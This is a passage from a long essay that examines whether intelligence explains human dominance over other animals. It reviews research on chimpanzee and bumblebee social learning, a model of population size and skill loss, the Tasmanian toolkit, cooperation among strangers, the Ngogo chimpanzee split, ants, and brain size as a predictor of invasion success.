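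The primatologist Kathelijne Koops tested whether wild chimpanzees from a community that doesn't crack nuts would invent the skill. The community lives in the Nimba Mountains, a few kilometres from Bossou. The University of Zurich's *Cracking Chimpanzee Culture* reports that her team first left out oil palm nuts and stones, then added a palm fruit, then put opened nuts on top of the stones, and finally supplied a kind of nut that is easier to crack. Over more than a year, 35 parties of chimpanzees visited and 11 examined the materials closely, but no chimpanzee cracked a nut or ate one, even when the researchers had already opened it. Critics reasonably reply that an animal with no interest in nuts has no reason to invent a way of opening them.

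Experiments on captive chimpanzees are inconclusive. In *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees*, none of the animals cracked nuts with tools. In a different experiment, a chimpanzee called Mawa did so when given the materials, but learned so quickly that the researchers suspected earlier experience. Even if Mawa did invent the technique, one success among many failures suggests that reinvention is rare. A skill that only a few individuals can reinvent will become common only if the rest learn it from others.

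Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, avoided the problem of motivation by using peanuts, which their chimpanzees clearly wanted. They gave a puzzle box to each of two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all, living in forested enclosures at the Chimfunshi sanctuary in Zambia. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a spring-loaded drawer, hold it open, drop the ball into a hole and let the drawer go back. About 75 balls lay around each box. In three months no chimpanzee solved it, although each group once broke off the lid and took the peanuts. The boxes stayed for another eight months, with less supervision, and keepers never found a ball inside.

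The researchers then took one female from each group indoors and trained each for about 20 minutes a day over eight days. The two females returned to their groups and used the box in 39 two-hour sessions over two months. Fourteen other chimpanzees learned to work it, each after watching at least nine successes from within a metre and a half. Chimpanzees that had seen more successes tended to start trying sooner and to succeed sooner. The researchers used a statistical model to compare the order of learning with the record of who had watched whom. They estimated that at least 18.5 per cent of the learning, and possibly all of it, was due to social transmission.

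This is strong evidence that chimpanzees can learn from each other what they have failed to find out alone. But most of them did not learn, and one female, Maggie, saw 289 successes without succeeding herself. The conditions also changed slightly between the two phases, because the researchers moved the box to the mesh of the indoor building and a person now supplied the peanuts. Van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open whether the learners copied the sequence of actions or only learned that the balls had something to do with the drawer. In the second case, the strict form of the reinvention hypothesis could still be true, but only if reinvention can include a good deal of social help.

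### Teaching, tool sets and lost inventions

Wild chimpanzees also help each other to learn. Between 2017 and 2025, camera traps at Dindefelo in Senegal recorded chimpanzees using sticks to collect algae, ants and termites. *Savanna chimpanzee tool and fruit transfers facilitate the transmission of technological behaviours* (Sánchez-Megías, Barciela and colleagues, 2026) reports 33 cases in which a tool passed from one animal to another. In one, an adult called Soukki left her stick in an ants' nest and brought back her infant, Saïsaï, who was wandering off. Saïsaï then pulled out the stick and ate the ants.

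That was the only time an animal offered its tool. In 14 cases the new user picked up a tool the other had just abandoned, in 13 the owner let the new user take it, and most of the rest were thefts or fallen fragments. The researchers excluded the abandoned tools and compared the 30 seconds before and after each remaining transfer. The share of time spent using tools fell by 32 percentage points for the animals that gave up a tool and rose by 56 points for those that received one.

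Biologists often define teaching as behaviour that is done in front of a learner, puts the teacher at a disadvantage or at least brings it no benefit, and helps the learner. Sánchez-Megías and colleagues count these transfers as teaching by that definition. Musgrave, Morgan and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about termite fishing in the Congo in *Tool transfers are a form of teaching among chimpanzees* (2016). The definition is easy to satisfy, though, because any animal that has just lost its stick will probably use sticks less for the next half minute. The main comparisons at Dindefelo use at most 11 transfers, and four of the 33 transfers went from offspring to their mothers. Soukki's behaviour looks like teaching in the ordinary sense, but most of the other cases look more like tolerance.

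Some chimpanzee techniques may have built up in steps. The University of Zurich's *"Genetic Time Machine" Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures* describes how chimpanzees in the Congo region push a strong stick through hard soil to reach a buried termite nest. They then pull a plant stem through their teeth to give it a brush-like tip, and thread it down the tunnel to fish out termites. Sticks rot, so archaeologists can't trace how this began. Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues looked for traces in the animals' genes instead in *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024), because genetic similarity shows which communities have exchanged migrating females.

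Across 35 sites, chimpanzee communities that shared tool sets were especially likely to show genetic signs of past contact, more so than those that shared simple tools or techniques without tools, as one would expect if chimpanzees rarely invent tool sets and young females carry them to new communities. The genes also suggested past contact where one site had a tool set and another had mainly its parts, so chimpanzees may have made the complex versions by adding to simple ones. The evidence is indirect, since no one has watched a tool set develop. The process has also not gone far, and *The origins of human cumulative culture* puts the limit at combinations of about three to five tools or steps.

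Useful inventions often fail to spread. At Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, chimpanzees chew leaves into a sponge for drinking. *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees reveals developmental pathways to innovation* (Bădescu, McKerracher and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-year-old female who instead used a clump of moss, which holds more water and needs no preparation. As far as the researchers could tell, no other chimpanzee took it up. But in another Ugandan community, the alpha male started using moss and others followed. Bădescu and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may overlook the inventions of the young and low-ranking, and tend to keep to tools they know.

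Lack of attention does not fully explain why chimpanzees build up so little knowledge over generations. In *Adolescent Chimpanzees Learn to Feed and Groom by Watching Others*, Yarbrough (2026) reports a nine-year study at Ngogo that recorded more than 1,600 cases of chimpanzees watching others intently, mostly during feeding or grooming. Infants mainly watched their mothers, but adolescents had turned to chimpanzees outside the family. Chimpanzees therefore have every part of the process to some degree. They invent, learn from others, occasionally help a learner and keep traditions for thousands of years, but they rarely add one improvement to another.

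### Bumblebees and open-ended culture

A bumblebee's brain has roughly a million nerve cells, yet bumblebees have passed a test much like the one at Chimfunshi. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes a small box with sugar solution under a rotating lid. To turn the lid, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which earned no reward, and then push a red tab. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one.

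Even training was difficult, because bees would not touch the blue tab until the researchers put sugar under it as well, and they often gave up when the sugar was withdrawn too quickly. The researchers then paired trained bees with 15 untrained ones. Five of the untrained bees learned the whole sequence after at most 13 hours with a trained bee, though they were never rewarded for the first step.

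All five bees that learned had partners that squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose partners pushed the tabs separately learned anything. A bee following close behind a squeezing partner has to squeeze through too, so it can pick up the movement without any idea of a plan. Bridges and colleagues admit that one bee in a million might solve the box alone. But a worker forages for only about eight days on average, which is shorter than the tests without a trained bee.

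Wild bumblebees have little chance to build on such learning. In temperate climates a colony lasts one season, and the young queens that survive it may never have watched an experienced forager. But if an insect can learn from another what it could not discover alone, this ability can't be what gave people control of the planet. So whether apes copy know-how matters less for explaining human dominance than it once seemed to.

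In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Morgan and Feldman argue that other animals also have accurate transmission and cumulative change, so neither can explain human success. Morgan gives two examples in Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024). A young leafcutter ant queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start her own colony's farm, and over millions of years the farmed fungus has become genetically different from the wild kind. Humpback whale songs change, spread between groups and grow more complex. Morgan thinks such systems eventually reach a limit, whereas human culture can keep going. He and Feldman call this open-endedness.

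Morgan's explanation is that people can handle long sequences with goals inside goals. To make his sons' breakfast, he has to fetch the bowls and pots, measure the ingredients, cook them while watching the heat, and serve them. Each is a goal with its own steps, which have to come in the right order. An animal that can't keep track of goals inside goals could copy a movement, or even add one or two improvements, but its culture would stop developing when the sequences became too long.

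Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, instead attributes the difference to discoveries of new natural effects, which he distinguishes from improvements to tools that use the same effects. He argues that these discoveries make human culture open-ended. Generations of craftsmen could improve the bow, but no amount of that work would supply the chemistry of explosives that a rifle needs.

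If Morgan and Feldman are right, human dominance again depends partly on the abilities of individual minds. Their proposal resembles the information capacity theory, because someone who can hold more in mind can manage more goals within goals. The cultural intelligence hypothesis, by contrast, emphasizes early skills for learning from others, and the bumblebee findings suggest that at least some kinds of social learning don't require a large brain.

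Calling this growth "open-ended" is also a prediction about the future, and the past record is uneven. Early humans made stone hand-axes to much the same design for hundreds of thousands of years, although they may have lacked the mental abilities in question. *Complexity and technological evolution* argues that scholars have assumed, more than shown, that technology becomes steadily more complex. Knowledge also takes more time and effort to learn as it accumulates, and *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* treats this as a constraint on further growth. People can partly avoid the problem by specialising, so that no one has to learn everything.

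### How many people it takes to keep a skill

A technique can disappear when the people who know it die before anyone has learned it properly. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model of how this risk depends on population size. Suppose that everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most of them end up less skilled than their model, but a few are lucky or have a good idea and end up better. The change in the population's average skill from one generation to the next is then

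change in mean skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

- N is the number of people whose skills the learners can compare and copy.
- ln N is the natural logarithm of N. It grows slowly, by about 0.69 each time N doubles.
- a measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original. It is large for skills that are hard to learn.
- b measures how much the copies vary. It is large when learners make very different mistakes or experiment a lot.
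- 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the lopsided curve, with a long upper tail, that Henrich used to describe the copies.

Given that curve, the most skilled person in a population of N is on average b × ln N above the mean. The learners who copy that person end up on average a − 0.577b below him or her. The mean therefore changes by b × ln N − (a − 0.577b), which equals the formula above.

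Skill holds steady when the change is zero, which requires 0.577 + ln N = a/b. Solving for N gives the critical population:

N = e^(a/b − 0.577)

Average skill declines below this number and improves above it. The critical population is about four people for a skill with a/b of 2, about 83 (e^4.423) if a/b is 5, and about 1,670 (e^7.423) if it is 8. The table shows the change per generation with b set to 1.

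| Population | Easier skill (a = 5) | Harder skill (a = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.73 | −3.73 |
| 83 | 0 | −3.00 |
| 400 | +1.57 | −1.43 |
| 1,670 | +3.00 | 0 |

A group of 400 would improve the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one, even though its members are as clever as those of the larger group. They may not lose it completely, because a simpler version is usually easier to copy. The decline can stop once people are making a version simple enough for a group of their size to maintain.

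N is the number of individuals a learner can learn from, which may be far smaller than the population. According to *The origins of human cumulative culture*, a male chimpanzee may see about 20 other adult males use tools in his lifetime, while a hunter-gatherer man may see more than 300. If we put these numbers into the model as an illustration, 20 individuals can sustain skills with a/b up to about 3.6, and 300 can sustain skills up to about 6.3. If every youngster learned only from its mother, the ln N term would vanish, and a skill would last only if a/b were below 0.577. No one has measured a or b for chimpanzees, but the calculation shows how an ape that copies well could still be stuck with simple tools.

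Laboratory work broadly supports the model. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reports that skills and solutions are more likely to accumulate in groups that are larger or partly connected, and when people can teach or talk. In a 2013 experiment by Derex and colleagues, players in groups of 2 to 16 learned to design an arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net in a computer game. The larger groups were better at keeping both skills. But these groups last only an hour or so, and their members can see exactly how well everyone else is doing, which is rarely as easy outside the laboratory.

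### Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain what archaeologists had found in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and its people had little or no outside contact until Europeans arrived, when they numbered an estimated 4,000. The Tasmanians had a much smaller set of tools than Aboriginal people on the mainland, with no boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets or stone axes with handles. Their ancestors had made bone tools and caught fish, but evidence of both largely disappears from the archaeological record by about 3,500 years ago.

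According to Henrich, the rising sea reduced the number of people from whom a Tasmanian could learn, and the harder skills then declined. In his account, the smaller population is enough to explain the losses, without any difference in intelligence. Some earlier explanations were less kind. In 1977 the archaeologist Rhys Jones asked whether the islanders were doomed to "a slow strangulation of the mind", a phrase that many people, including Aboriginal Tasmanians, have found offensive.

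Other scholars doubt that the Tasmanians suffered a harmful loss. In 2006 the anthropologist Dwight Read argued that their tools suited the way they lived, and that hunter-gatherers make elaborate equipment mainly where food is risky to obtain. The islanders could get seals, shellfish and wallabies, and seal meat has far more fat than most fish, so giving up fishing may have been sensible. The Tasmanians may also never have had some of the missing tools, if mainlanders invented or adopted them after the separation.

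The model also requires a/b to be above about 8.9 for a population of 4,000 to lose a skill. That might be true of a seagoing canoe, but it seems high for a pointed bone. If people could learn only from a few neighbouring bands, N would be much smaller than 4,000 and the explanation would work better. But since no one has measured a, b or the effective N, the model can fit almost any loss after the fact.

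Critics also object to the assumptions. Learners can't always tell who is most skilled, and that person may be far away or unwilling to help. People often learn from their parents or copy the majority, and some of these ways of learning shrink or remove the advantage of a large population. Krist Vaesen and colleagues made these objections in 2016 and also argued that the archaeological evidence linking population size to complex culture was weak. Henrich and several co-authors defended the link in reply.

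Comparisons between living or recent societies have given mixed results. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that Pacific islands with more people had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complicated ones. Studies of hunter-gatherers have mostly found that the environment predicts their tools better than population size does. These findings may be compatible, because islanders learn mostly from other islanders, whereas a small mainland group can also learn from its neighbours, so its own size is a poor measure of how many people share knowledge with one another.

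A better-documented loss took place in north-western Greenland in the nineteenth century, when an epidemic struck an isolated group of about 200 Inuit and killed many of the older, more knowledgeable people. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, bows or fishing spears, and lived without them for decades, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in the 1860s and taught them the skills again. They had needed these things all along and adopted them again at once, so they hadn't lost them by choice or for lack of intelligence. But the group had kept its dog sledges and snow houses, which are also complex, so population size can't be all that matters.

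The Tasmanian record also shows that accumulated technology cannot fully explain human dominance. With only a few dozen kinds of tool, the islanders hunted seals and kangaroos, paddled bark canoes to nearby islands and burned the bush to keep it open for game. Even without rifles, their spears, fire and group hunting were enough to stop any other animal in Tasmania from driving them off their land.

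## Cooperation in large groups

The Tasmanians could hold their land with simple tools partly because they worked together. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Sapiens* (2014) that humans rule the planet mainly because only they can cooperate flexibly with huge numbers of strangers. Ants work together in huge numbers, but rigidly and mostly with close relatives, while chimpanzees are flexible but cooperate only with animals they know well. Harari has said that a chimpanzee would probably outlast him on a desert island, but that a thousand people would easily beat a thousand chimpanzees because the chimpanzees could not organise themselves. He thinks shared beliefs make human cooperation on this scale possible. For example, two strangers can trade because both trust the same banknotes.

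In *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023) give more importance to peace between neighbouring groups. Hunter-gatherers move between camps and form alliances with people in other groups, so ideas and help can travel far. Chimpanzee communities are mostly hostile to each other, which limits how far a skill can spread.

The very large groups in Harari's argument are recent, though. Cities of tens of thousands are only about 6,000 years old, and people had spread over most of the world long before that in bands of a few dozen. A typical band was no bigger than a chimpanzee community, so group size can't explain why the band was so much more powerful. Weapons, language and links between bands may explain part of it. Cooperation among millions better explains why people can now decide whether gorillas survive.

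### How strangers come to trust each other

Any group that works together has to deal with free riders, who take the benefits and leave the work to others. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied this problem in an experiment published in 2002. Students in groups of four each received 20 units of money and decided how much to put into a common pot. Each unit in the pot paid 0.4 units to every member, including the person who gave it, for a total of 1.6. If all four gave everything, each finished with 32 units. If one kept everything while the others gave everything, the free rider finished with 44 and the others with 24.

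Contributions fell from round to round when the students could do nothing about free riders. They rose when each student could pay one unit to take three from someone else. This happened even though the groups changed every round, so punishers could not expect to benefit later. If the three contributors each spend two units punishing the free rider, the free rider loses 18 units and finishes with 26, less than the 32 that contributing would have earned.

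But the punishers finish with 22, and a contributor who left the punishing to others would have kept 24, so people can free-ride on punishment too. Institutions can solve this by paying someone to punish. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The official who enforced the rule kept half of the fines.

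Reputation is cheaper than punishment, but it works only if people know whom they are dealing with. In a model by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, helping costs the helper c and is worth b to the person who receives it, and q is the chance that the helper knows that person's reputation. A habit of helping only those with good reputations can last only if

q > c/b

If the helper loses a quarter of what the recipient gains, helping persists only when q, the chance that one person knows another's reputation, is above 0.25. In a band of 50, where everyone knows everyone, q is close to 1. In a town of 10,000 where each person knows 500 others, q is about 0.05, and helping dies out. Language raises q because people can ask about a stranger, and written records raise it further.

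Division of labour gives people a reason to deal with strangers, and it began long before towns. According to *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees*, men in hunter-gatherer societies do most of the hunting and women most of the gathering, and they bring food back to camp to prepare and share. Chimpanzees mostly eat food where they find it. Sharing also lets women have children closer together, so cooperation contributes directly to human population growth.

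People can also build large groups out of small ones. *Flexibility in the social structure of male chimpanzees* suggests that humans may be able to live in ever larger societies because they combine several kinds of social organisation. In an army, for example, if every officer directs ten people, five levels below the commander are enough to include 100,000 soldiers, and nobody needs to know more than eleven others to receive and pass on orders. Many of those soldiers may be conscripts, but large-scale cooperation gives a species power over other animals even when some of its members are forced to take part.

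### Chimpanzee hunts, patrols and warnings

Chimpanzees in the Taï forest hunt monkeys in the treetops, usually in groups. Samuni, Preis and colleagues (2018), in *Reward of labor coordination and hunting success in wild chimpanzees*, recorded 143 hunts. Lone hunters succeeded 16 per cent of the time and groups 61 per cent. Among the adults that begged for meat after a kill, 97 per cent of those that had hunted got some, compared with 70 per cent of those that had not. The hunters had not begged longer or harder, so the extra meat looks like a reward for taking part. Most bystanders that begged still got meat, which shows that free riding is common and that chimpanzees mostly tolerate it.

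It is less clear how much the hunters coordinate. Samuni and colleagues didn't examine whether the chimpanzees adjusted their movements to each other, and several animals chasing the same monkey will trap it more often than one would, even if each is hunting for itself. At Kanyawara, in Uganda, the chance of a hunt rose from under 5 per cent in parties with two males to about 40 per cent in parties with ten. But *When cooperation begets cooperation* reports that two males there were much keener hunters than the rest, and that hunts rarely happened without such animals. Larger parties may hunt more partly because they are more likely to include a keen hunter.

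Chimpanzees also patrol their borders, travelling silently and close together. When they meet neighbours, they usually only exchange calls. Samuni, Crockford and Wittig (2021), in *Group-level cooperation in chimpanzees is shaped by strong social ties*, counted 491 encounters between communities at Taï and found that about 1 per cent led to a death. On average, three or four males and five females took part. Both sexes were more likely to join if a close relative or regular grooming partner was there, even after the researchers allowed for how much time the animals normally spent together. Chimpanzees seem to take the risk because they trust particular companions, and a chimpanzee cannot form such bonds with thousands of others.

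Chimpanzees also tend to avoid fights unless they outnumber their opponents. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which researchers played the call of a single unfamiliar male from a loudspeaker. Parties with at least three adult males called back or approached, while those with fewer stayed quiet. Mathematical models based on such experiments suggest that chimpanzees will fight when they outnumber the other side by about 1.5 to 1. This caution is consistent with their attacks on people, in which the victims are nearly always small children, and it makes an attack on a whole village unlikely.

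Chimpanzees also warn each other of danger. For *Information transfer efficiency differs in wild chimpanzees and bonobos*, Girard-Buttoz, Surbeck and colleagues (2020) hid model vipers on forest paths and filmed the reactions of 82 apes. Chimpanzees were more likely to call if they had not yet heard an alarm, when a warning is most useful, whereas bonobos were more likely to call after hearing one. Chimpanzees that arrived late were less likely than late-arriving bonobos to jump when they saw the model, presumably because they already knew about it. But a call reaches only animals within earshot and can't convey plans for the future.

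### The rise and split of the Ngogo community

The largest known chimpanzee community lived at Ngogo in Uganda, where researchers began following it in 1995. A typical community has about 50 members, but Ngogo had 154 by early 2010 and about 200 a few years later.

Violence probably helped the Ngogo chimpanzee community to grow. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 members of neighbouring communities between 1998 and 2008. Thirteen of them lived to the north-east, where the community took 6.4 square kilometres in 2009, enlarging its territory by 22 per cent. Females had 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after it. An infant's chance of dying before the age of three fell from 41 to 8 per cent. At the later rates, a female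 who lived to 50 could expect 7.4 of her young to reach the age of three, compared with 2.2 at the earlier rates.

Wood and colleagues checked whether the forest had become more productive, and found that no more trees were in fruit after the expansion than before. They think the females ate better on the new land, and that the weakened neighbours killed fewer infants. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one community before and after one event, with no similar community for comparison. The numbers are also small, so the risk of infant death before the expansion could have been anything from 1.5 to 21.5 times the later risk. Still, this is the best evidence that chimpanzees can take land from other chimpanzees by organised violence and raise more young as a result.

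The community began to split in 2015. Its members had long belonged to looser clusters that mixed freely. On 24 June, the primatologist Aaron Sandel watched a party from the Western cluster come near one from the Central cluster. According to Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’*, the Western animals went quiet and then ran, and the Central ones chased them. After that, the clusters increasingly avoided each other. By 2018 they were separate communities with their own territories. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) reports 83 chimpanzees in the Western group and 107 in the Central one.

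The Western group then began to kill its former companions. Larson (2026), in *Why chimp friends turned into foes in an unprecedented 'civil war'*, describes the death of Basie, a 36-year-old Central male, in 2019. A patrol of about 13 Western adults arrived towards dusk, and three of them surrounded him in a tree. When he jumped down, ten animals piled onto him and bit him. A friend of more than ten years, a 53-year-old male, helped him back towards the middle of their territory and stayed with him overnight. Basie was close to death the next morning. Another Central male, Morton, had been friends with a Western male called Garrison before the split. Western chimpanzees killed Morton in 2024, according to Dunn (2026), in *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?*

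*Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) counts 24 attacks over seven years, which killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. Two more males, one of them adolescent, and two infants died in 2025 and early 2026. Prothom Alo's *Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree* (April 2026) therefore puts the toll at 28. Another 14 adolescent and adult Central males had disappeared by 2024 without signs of illness, so the true number is probably higher. The Western group has apparently lost no one. It was smaller at first but now has more members and more land than the Central group.

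### What Ngogo shows about group size

Size may well have strained the Ngogo chimpanzee community. Sandel's colleague John Mitani suggested that the chimpanzees became "a victim of their own success". A group of n animals contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so growing from 50 animals to 200 raises the number of possible relationships from 1,225 to 19,900, but each animal has no more time for grooming.

But several other things happened at about the same time. Five adult males and a female died in 2014, and some of those males had strong ties across the whole community. A new alpha male took over in 2015, and a respiratory epidemic killed 25 chimpanzees in 2017. A single case can't show which of these events mattered most, or whether the community would have stayed together at 200 members without the deaths.

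The other known split makes size look even less decisive. At Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, a community far smaller than Ngogo's divided, and one side killed all six males and a female on the other. Ngogo had stayed together for years with well over a hundred members. Researchers had been feeding the Gombe chimpanzees bananas, which may have affected their behaviour, but key males had died there too. The two cases suggest that chimpanzee cooperation depends on a few well-connected individuals whom the group can't easily replace, and they don't reveal any fixed number at which it fails.

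Ngogo is also unusual. Its forest is rich in food, and *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* reports that the community killed neighbours at a higher rate than any other at a long-term study site, 1.38 a year. Genetic evidence suggests that chimpanzee communities split only about once every 500 years, so researchers may wait a long time for a comparable case.

The Ngogo chimpanzees kept cooperating after they split into two communities, both larger than normal, and the Western males worked together well enough to defeat a bigger group. But unlike some human groups, they could not divide and stay on good terms. The Hutterites, Christians in North America who own their property in common, usually divide a colony when it approaches 150 people. They plan the move in advance, share out the assets and remain in the same church.

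### Bonobos across borders

Bonobos are much friendlier to their neighbours than chimpanzees are. *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos* (Samuni and Surbeck, 2023) describes two groups at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo that met nearly 100 times in two years. Members of the two groups groomed each other and shared food. A few individuals did most of the grooming and sharing, and they linked the groups (Harvard Gazette, *Bonobos offer insight into evolution of cooperation*, 2023).

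Cheng, Samuni and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos*, recorded 63 cases at Kokolopori in which members of two groups together attacked another bonobo. Females acting without males carried out 51 of these attacks, and the target was usually a male. No one at a long-term study site has seen bonobos gang up to kill a member of another group.

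According to Zimmer (2023), anthropologists had speculated that cooperation between groups arose from powerful brains that allowed language and cultural traditions. Bonobos show that a simple form of it needs no language. But bonobo alliances within a single group average only 2.4 animals, while chimpanzee patrols average about 8 at Taï and 13 at Ngogo. Bonobos from groups that meet often also know one another, so they aren't strangers in Harari's sense. Tolerance may have been a necessary step towards human societies, but it hasn't led bonobos to build anything larger.

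### Ants

Ants are the hardest case for the view that large-scale cooperation explains human dominance, because some of them cooperate on a scale that people matched only recently. In 2002 Tatiana Giraud and colleagues described a supercolony of Argentine ants that stretched along 6,000 kilometres of coast from Italy to Atlantic Spain. Ants from opposite ends accepted each other, although they had never met and were barely related. They recognise fellow members by waxy chemicals on the body, so they don't need to know each other's reputations, and q in the model of reputation can be zero.

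Ants also farm and fight wars. A leafcutter colony can have several million workers, who divide the work of cutting leaves, tending the fungus they eat and removing waste. Melissa Thomas and colleagues estimated in 2006 that 15 million workers died in six months along the border between two supercolonies of Argentine ants near San Diego. An ant's brain has only about 250,000 nerve cells, a quarter as many as a bumblebee's.

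Large numbers alone have not made ants serious rivals to humans. There are about 20 quadrillion ants, or more than two million for every person, and they do take land from other animals. On Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, supercolonies of yellow crazy ants killed millions of the red crabs that had dominated the forest floor. The Australian authorities dropped poisoned bait from helicopters and then, in 2016, released a tiny wasp that attacks the scale insects whose sugary waste feeds the ants. The ants could not work out where the wasps had come from or why their food was running out.

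Individual ants can learn, and a colony can move workers from one job to another as conditions change. But colonies acquire new ways of fighting mainly through evolution, which is slow, while people can change tactics within a season. People still don't always win. The United States spread poison over large parts of the South in the 1960s and 1970s to get rid of the red fire ant, but the ant kept spreading.

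A species with rigid cooperation can do expensive damage and be impossible to remove. To threaten humanity, it would also have to take food or land faster than people could find a response. The competition equations allow this, but ants need too little of what people need to do it. They ruin some crops and pastures without reducing the human population.

Intelligence and large-scale cooperation can occur separately. Ants cooperate on a vast scale without much intelligence, while orangutans live mostly alone even though they did nearly as well as chimpanzees on many of the tests. Human cooperation, however, probably does depend on intelligence. People have to understand a rule before they can punish someone for breaking it, and they need language to ask about a stranger's reputation or agree on a new plan. Those abilities are not enough on their own, because chimpanzees as clever as people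 would still have trouble raising an army larger than one community if they stayed as hostile to their neighbours as they are now.

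## Whether the cleverer species usually wins

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues that human dominance over chimpanzees is a sample of one, and so is weak evidence that the cleverer species usually wins. Adding gorillas, dolphins and dogs hardly enlarges the sample, because humans win each time, and anything else peculiar to humans, such as speech or fire, would explain those results equally well. A better test is whether, among other animals, cleverer species tend to prevail over less clever ones.

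### Leopards, elephants and ants

Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but leopards still kill them. Boesch (1991), in *The Effects of Leopard Predation on Grouping Patterns in Forest Chimpanzees*, examined whether this danger influences how chimpanzees form groups. Lions are a rarer threat. Kyoto University's *Causes of mortality in M group chimpanzees during 19 years (1980-1999)* lists 207 deaths in one community at Mahale in Tanzania. Predators caused at least six, all in 1989. Disease caused 56 and other chimpanzees caused 18, while the cause of 91 is unknown.

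Chimpanzees sometimes fight back against leopards, and a party at Mahale once dragged a leopard cub from its den and killed it. But chimpanzees have not cleared leopards out of any forest, the way farmers have in much of Africa and Asia.

AI Impacts' example of elephants and moths is weaker than it looks, because the two want almost none of the same things and so have no conflict for elephants to win. Elephants and ants are a better example, because ants can stop elephants from eating a tree even though elephants have one of the largest brains of any land animal and an ant's brain is smaller than a pinhead. In East Africa, some ants live in the swollen thorns of an acacia called the whistling thorn, and they swarm into the trunk of any elephant that tries to eat the tree. In 2010, Jacob Goheen and Todd Palmer reported an experiment in which young elephants ate whistling thorn as readily as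 their favourite acacia once the researchers had removed the ants, and avoided both trees when there were ants on the branches.

Single cases can also support the idea that the cleverer species wins. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) mentions a hypothesis that dingoes displaced the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, from mainland Australia partly because dingoes had larger brains. Since anyone can find examples for either side, the premise needs to be tested on many species at once.

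### Surviving in a new place

For centuries, people have released animals outside their native range, whether for hunting, for farming or by accident. Biologists can use these releases to find out what kinds of species cope with an unfamiliar place.

Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, analysed about 440 introductions of 66 mammal species. Roughly 77 per cent of the introductions produced a lasting population. Absolute brain mass did not predict success (p = 0.84), but brain mass relative to body size did when the researchers compared species within the same order, such as primates or carnivores.

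Larger brains probably help a released species succeed, but the benefit could be slight or considerable. The logarithm of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose by 1.45, with a standard error of 0.64, for each unit of relative brain size, which is also a logarithm. Two standard errors either side give a range of about 0.2 to 2.7. The effect remained when the researchers accounted for the number of animals released and the range of habitats each species uses.

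Daniel Sol and other colleagues had already found the same pattern in more than 600 introductions of birds. In *Smart Moves* (2011), Amiel, Tingley and Shine found it in amphibians and reptiles in six of seven world regions, all except Australasia.

Other studies found no such advantage. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot Success in Establishing Thriving Naturalized Populations* reports that relative brain size did not predict which parrots began breeding in the United States (p = 0.341), but the time since their first introduction did. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* reports that among 39 species of introduced fish, the number of young and the parents' investment in them predicted success, but brain size did not. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* compared 121 bird families and found that larger-brained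 families were no more likely to have species living on islands. Small-brained pigeons and rails were as good at reaching islands as crows and parrots.

Overall, the studies suggest that a relatively large brain gives a modest advantage in some groups of animals but not in others. Relative brain size is also only a rough guide to intelligence, as the encephalization quotient showed. And these studies measure whether a species survives in a new place, not whether it dominates there. A deer species that finds enough food and avoids predators can settle in a new country without displacing any other species.

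Some small-brained animals do well in difficult places. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* gives the example of grouse, which live all year in harsh and changeable weather. Even within a species, quick learners don't always do best. *The quick are the dead* reports that pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild. It also describes laboratory fruit flies bred to learn better, which lived shorter lives and were poorer competitors as larvae.

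### Large brains and extinction

A large brain takes a lot of energy to grow, so larger-brained mammals usually have longer pregnancies and wean their young later. In *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (2016), Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues tested how this affects a species' risk of extinction. They used data on 474 mammal species and path analysis, which separates a trait's direct effect from the effects it has through other traits.

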